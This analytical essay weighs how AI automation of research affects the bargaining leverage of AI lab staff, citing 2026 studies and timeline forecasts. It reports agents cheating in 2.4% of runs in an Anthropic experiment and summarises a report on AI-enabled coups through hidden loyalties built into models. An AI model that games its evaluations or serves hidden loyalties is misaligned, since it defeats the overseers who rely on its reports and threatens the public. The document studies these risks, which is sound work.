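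OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up published on 18 November, estimated how often AI agents finish the research tasks they are given. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

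The 46% does not mean that OpenAI needs people for only 54% of its research, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and presumably keep many of those they expect an agent to get wrong. People also have to check which tasks the agent completed properly. In the September study, an AI classifier judged the results, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that study needed at least one human intervention.

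The rise since March is better evidence than the level, although the mix of tasks may have changed. If researchers were handing over harder work by October, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

The September study also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. The measure is crude because it counts text, and deciding what to research takes far fewer words than writing the resulting code. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that its staff still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In November the company said that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

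Some employees have already lost a source of leverage. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions and moved on to other improvements. Its members kept their jobs, but they could no longer slow the lab down by withholding that help.

### Agents that compete with researchers

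An experiment at Anthropic compared agents with people more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results on a leaderboard.

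For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers earned. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200. (The $960 leaves out the computing power used to train and test the small models.)

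The contest favored the agents, however. The researchers submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for dividing the work, with people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining those methods.

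Chen and colleagues found that agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For problems like these, a lab may not need experienced staff to suggest where to begin. It does need somebody to check for cheating, which the researchers detected in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, but Claude did much of the checking.

These problems had ready-made tests, so an agent could check within about an hour whether an idea had worked. The experiment can't show whether agents could replace staff who decide which problems matter, or who work on problems where nobody yet knows how to measure success.

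### Whether AI can judge what is worth researching

Researchers call this kind of judgment "research taste", and the evidence on it is mixed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model they report, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

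With only 92 pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would succeed. One commenter on the online post about *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources "to give a considered opinion". A lab that trusted its senior researchers' judgment would not hand these decisions to a model that scored 60%, but the score doesn't prove that the researchers' choices would have turned out better.

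Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave each model a fixed research problem, let it design a series of experiments that a separate AI coder carried out, and scored it on the results. The comparison group was 24 human experts, many of them recently at leading labs. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human's score on each task with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval for its advantage in computing time was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

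This result is compatible with Baig and colleagues' findings. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well a model pursues a set goal on tasks with quick, clear feedback, while Baig and colleagues tested how well it chooses among goals. *IdeaTaste* (2026), another large test, found a weakness at the step between choosing a goal and pursuing it. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models took up many of the same topics and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success.

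A company can't assume that a model that codes better will also have better judgment. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compared 11 models and found that scores on a standard coding test explained only 39% of the variation in their judgment on long tasks. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help.

These studies suggest that people who choose research problems are harder to replace than people who carry out well-defined ones, but that advantage may not last long. On Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the best models' efficiency at designing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. Depending on which trend matters more to a lab, its experimenters could lose their advantage over AI in months or keep some of it for years.

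### The forecast for 2027

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied the combined effect of these changes inside one company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee who did not work on the study, summarizes it.

Cotra writes that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

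A week of research at Anthropic now produces about as much progress as two weeks did a year earlier, so a week's stoppage would lose the company more progress. But if AI is doing much of the extra work, the share that needs people has probably fallen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much that share has fallen.

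The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply changed its predictions because of the study. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before the study, the group member who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

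The group defines the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. In practice, a company can use both. Suppose that human researchers alone could produce 10 units of progress a month, AI researchers alone 12, and the two together 20. The company would have reached the milestone, but a complete walkout would still cut its progress from 20 units a month to 12, a 40% drop. Staff could therefore keep considerable leverage for a while after the forecast came true.

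The forecast is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer, and they could not settle on why the model was wrong.

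Even so, the dates matter because the unions are only now approaching a ballot at DeepMind. If they win it in late February 2027, talks about actual terms might not begin until May. If the forecast is right and applies to Google as well as Anthropic, staff would then have a few months to bargain before the milestone. Losing the ballot would delay a second attempt until 2030.

### Why the remaining people could become more powerful

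Automation may concentrate researchers' leverage in fewer tasks before removing it. OpenAI explains in its September study that as agents take over more work, the tasks they do worst will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main limits on progress. Developing a new training method involves designing it, testing it, writing software to run it at scale and adding it to the next model. If agents do eight of ten essential steps, people can still stop the project by refusing to do the other two.

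In that case, s is a poor guide to workers' leverage if it means the share of tasks that people perform. A lab cares about the share of progress it would lose if those people stopped working, which could stay close to 100% until AI can do every essential step. Leverage would then keep rising with V until that point and collapse suddenly.

Cotra estimates that AI has made Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report. This gain in labor produces a much smaller gain in overall progress because research also needs computing power for experiments. In her simple model, labor and computing power matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labor.

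If all the human researchers walked out and AI could carry on with nine-tenths of the work by itself, the lab's research would slow by only about 5%, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. If the agents could do nothing useful without people to direct them, a walkout would stop research. Staff could therefore have almost no leverage or a great deal with the same tenfold gain. OpenAI's findings on planning and human intervention suggest that in 2026 the labs were still closer to the second case.

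That helps staff only if nearly all of them take part. When each researcher can direct several agents at once, those who stay can cover for those who leave by running more. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers are running four or more agents at a time. A strike by 1,200 people in London could lose its force well before a strike by all DeepMind staff would.

The people who remain essential may be the least likely to strike. They would probably be senior researchers who choose projects and control the largest training runs, and Google could buy off such a small group more easily than a larger one. Labs also have a strong incentive to design their next models to do whatever tasks still slow their research.

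### Other ways to lose leverage

Leverage could fall without further automation. If investors lost confidence in AI and cut funding, V would fall, labs would hire less, and an engineer who resigned would struggle to find an equally good job. In the invented example, halving V in year 1 would cut leverage from 1.4 to 0.7 with s unchanged. Google can pay for research out of its advertising profits, so DeepMind's staff are less exposed to this than staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. But Google might be more reluctant to give up government contracts if its other customers were spending less.

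Labs may also get better at working around a stoppage. OpenAI faced a similar disruption in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. The computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Google might respond the same way to a research strike against one Gemini training run. It would still lose time on its main model, but much less of its computing power would sit idle than the strikers might hope.

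A deliberate slowdown in AI development would give a union more time before AI can replace researchers. But it would also make a strike less of a threat to a lab, because a lab that has agreed not to race loses less when its work stops.

### What happens when nobody can refuse

AI lab workers' loss of leverage could be an early case of a much wider change. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that anyone trying to seize power illegally has so far needed help from many people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. The attempt fails if enough of them refuse. A leader with AI systems able to do those jobs could seize power without their help.

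Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to such a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people trust and deploy. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and attack computer networks better than their opponents.

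Lab staff matter most on the second route, because building a hidden loyalty into a model today would mean deceiving or recruiting some of the engineers who train it. Any of them might refuse or tell the public. If AI does the training, an executive may not need to recruit anyone.

Surveillance has a similar weakness that AI could remove. A secret police force that wants to read everyone's messages needs many readers, and some of them may leak what they are doing. With AI, no human reader would have to agree to help. Lovely quotes Dario Amodei's January 2026 warning that AI might produce "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government".

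Human refusal has often been a weak check. Many soldiers have obeyed illegal orders, and only a handful of Google's employees resigned over the Pentagon deal. AI could in principle be a stronger check, if developers trained it to refuse unlawful commands and it did so every time. But whoever controls the training could remove that refusal, and a model can't resign or go to a journalist unless somebody has given it the means. The report therefore mainly proposes outside checks, such as independent audits for hidden loyalties, wider access to the best models and government purchases from several suppliers.

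The argument gives lab staff a reason to care about more than their own contracts. If they are among the last people who can refuse to build such systems, they could use the time they have to put other checks in place.

### Gains that could outlast the leverage

The right to refuse military work seems to be the demand the staff are most likely to win, but it may be among the least durable. It protects an engineer while the company needs an engineer to do that work. Once an AI system can do it, her contract still lets her refuse, but her refusal no longer hinders the project. The same is true of a promise not to discipline people who refuse.

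Other contract terms would last longer. Redundancy pay is worth most when automation arrives. Freedom to criticize a former employer is useful to people who have lost their jobs. A binding limit in Google's agreement with the Pentagon would apply whether people or AI had trained the model. But Google and the Pentagon could agree to remove it unless someone else had the right to object.

Statutes are harder to undo and cover every company in a country, including those whose staff never organized. But the government writing the law may also be a customer of the labs. Staff have no direct power over legislators, but they can advise them on what to regulate. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does. That is a good reason to protect whistleblowers now. A law that relied only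 on whistleblowers would become less effective as automation left fewer people who saw the work, so it would also need inspectors with access to the labs' records.

Board seats give staff a vote even after they lose the ability to strike, but staff could lose the seats too if the rules tie them to headcount. German law gives employees a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 500 workers, and half in companies with more than 2,000. A lab that replaced its researchers with AI could shrink below those thresholds. Seats written into a company's charter and filled by an outside body would avoid that problem.

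Lovely puts great weight on precedents. The one set by Project Maven only partly lasted. Pentagon officials still distrusted Google eight years later, but Google had dropped its pledge after seven. A precedent also weakens when the circumstances behind it change. Managers in 2018 gave way to engineers they could not easily replace, and managers with an automated lab would have little reason to think the same threat applied to them.
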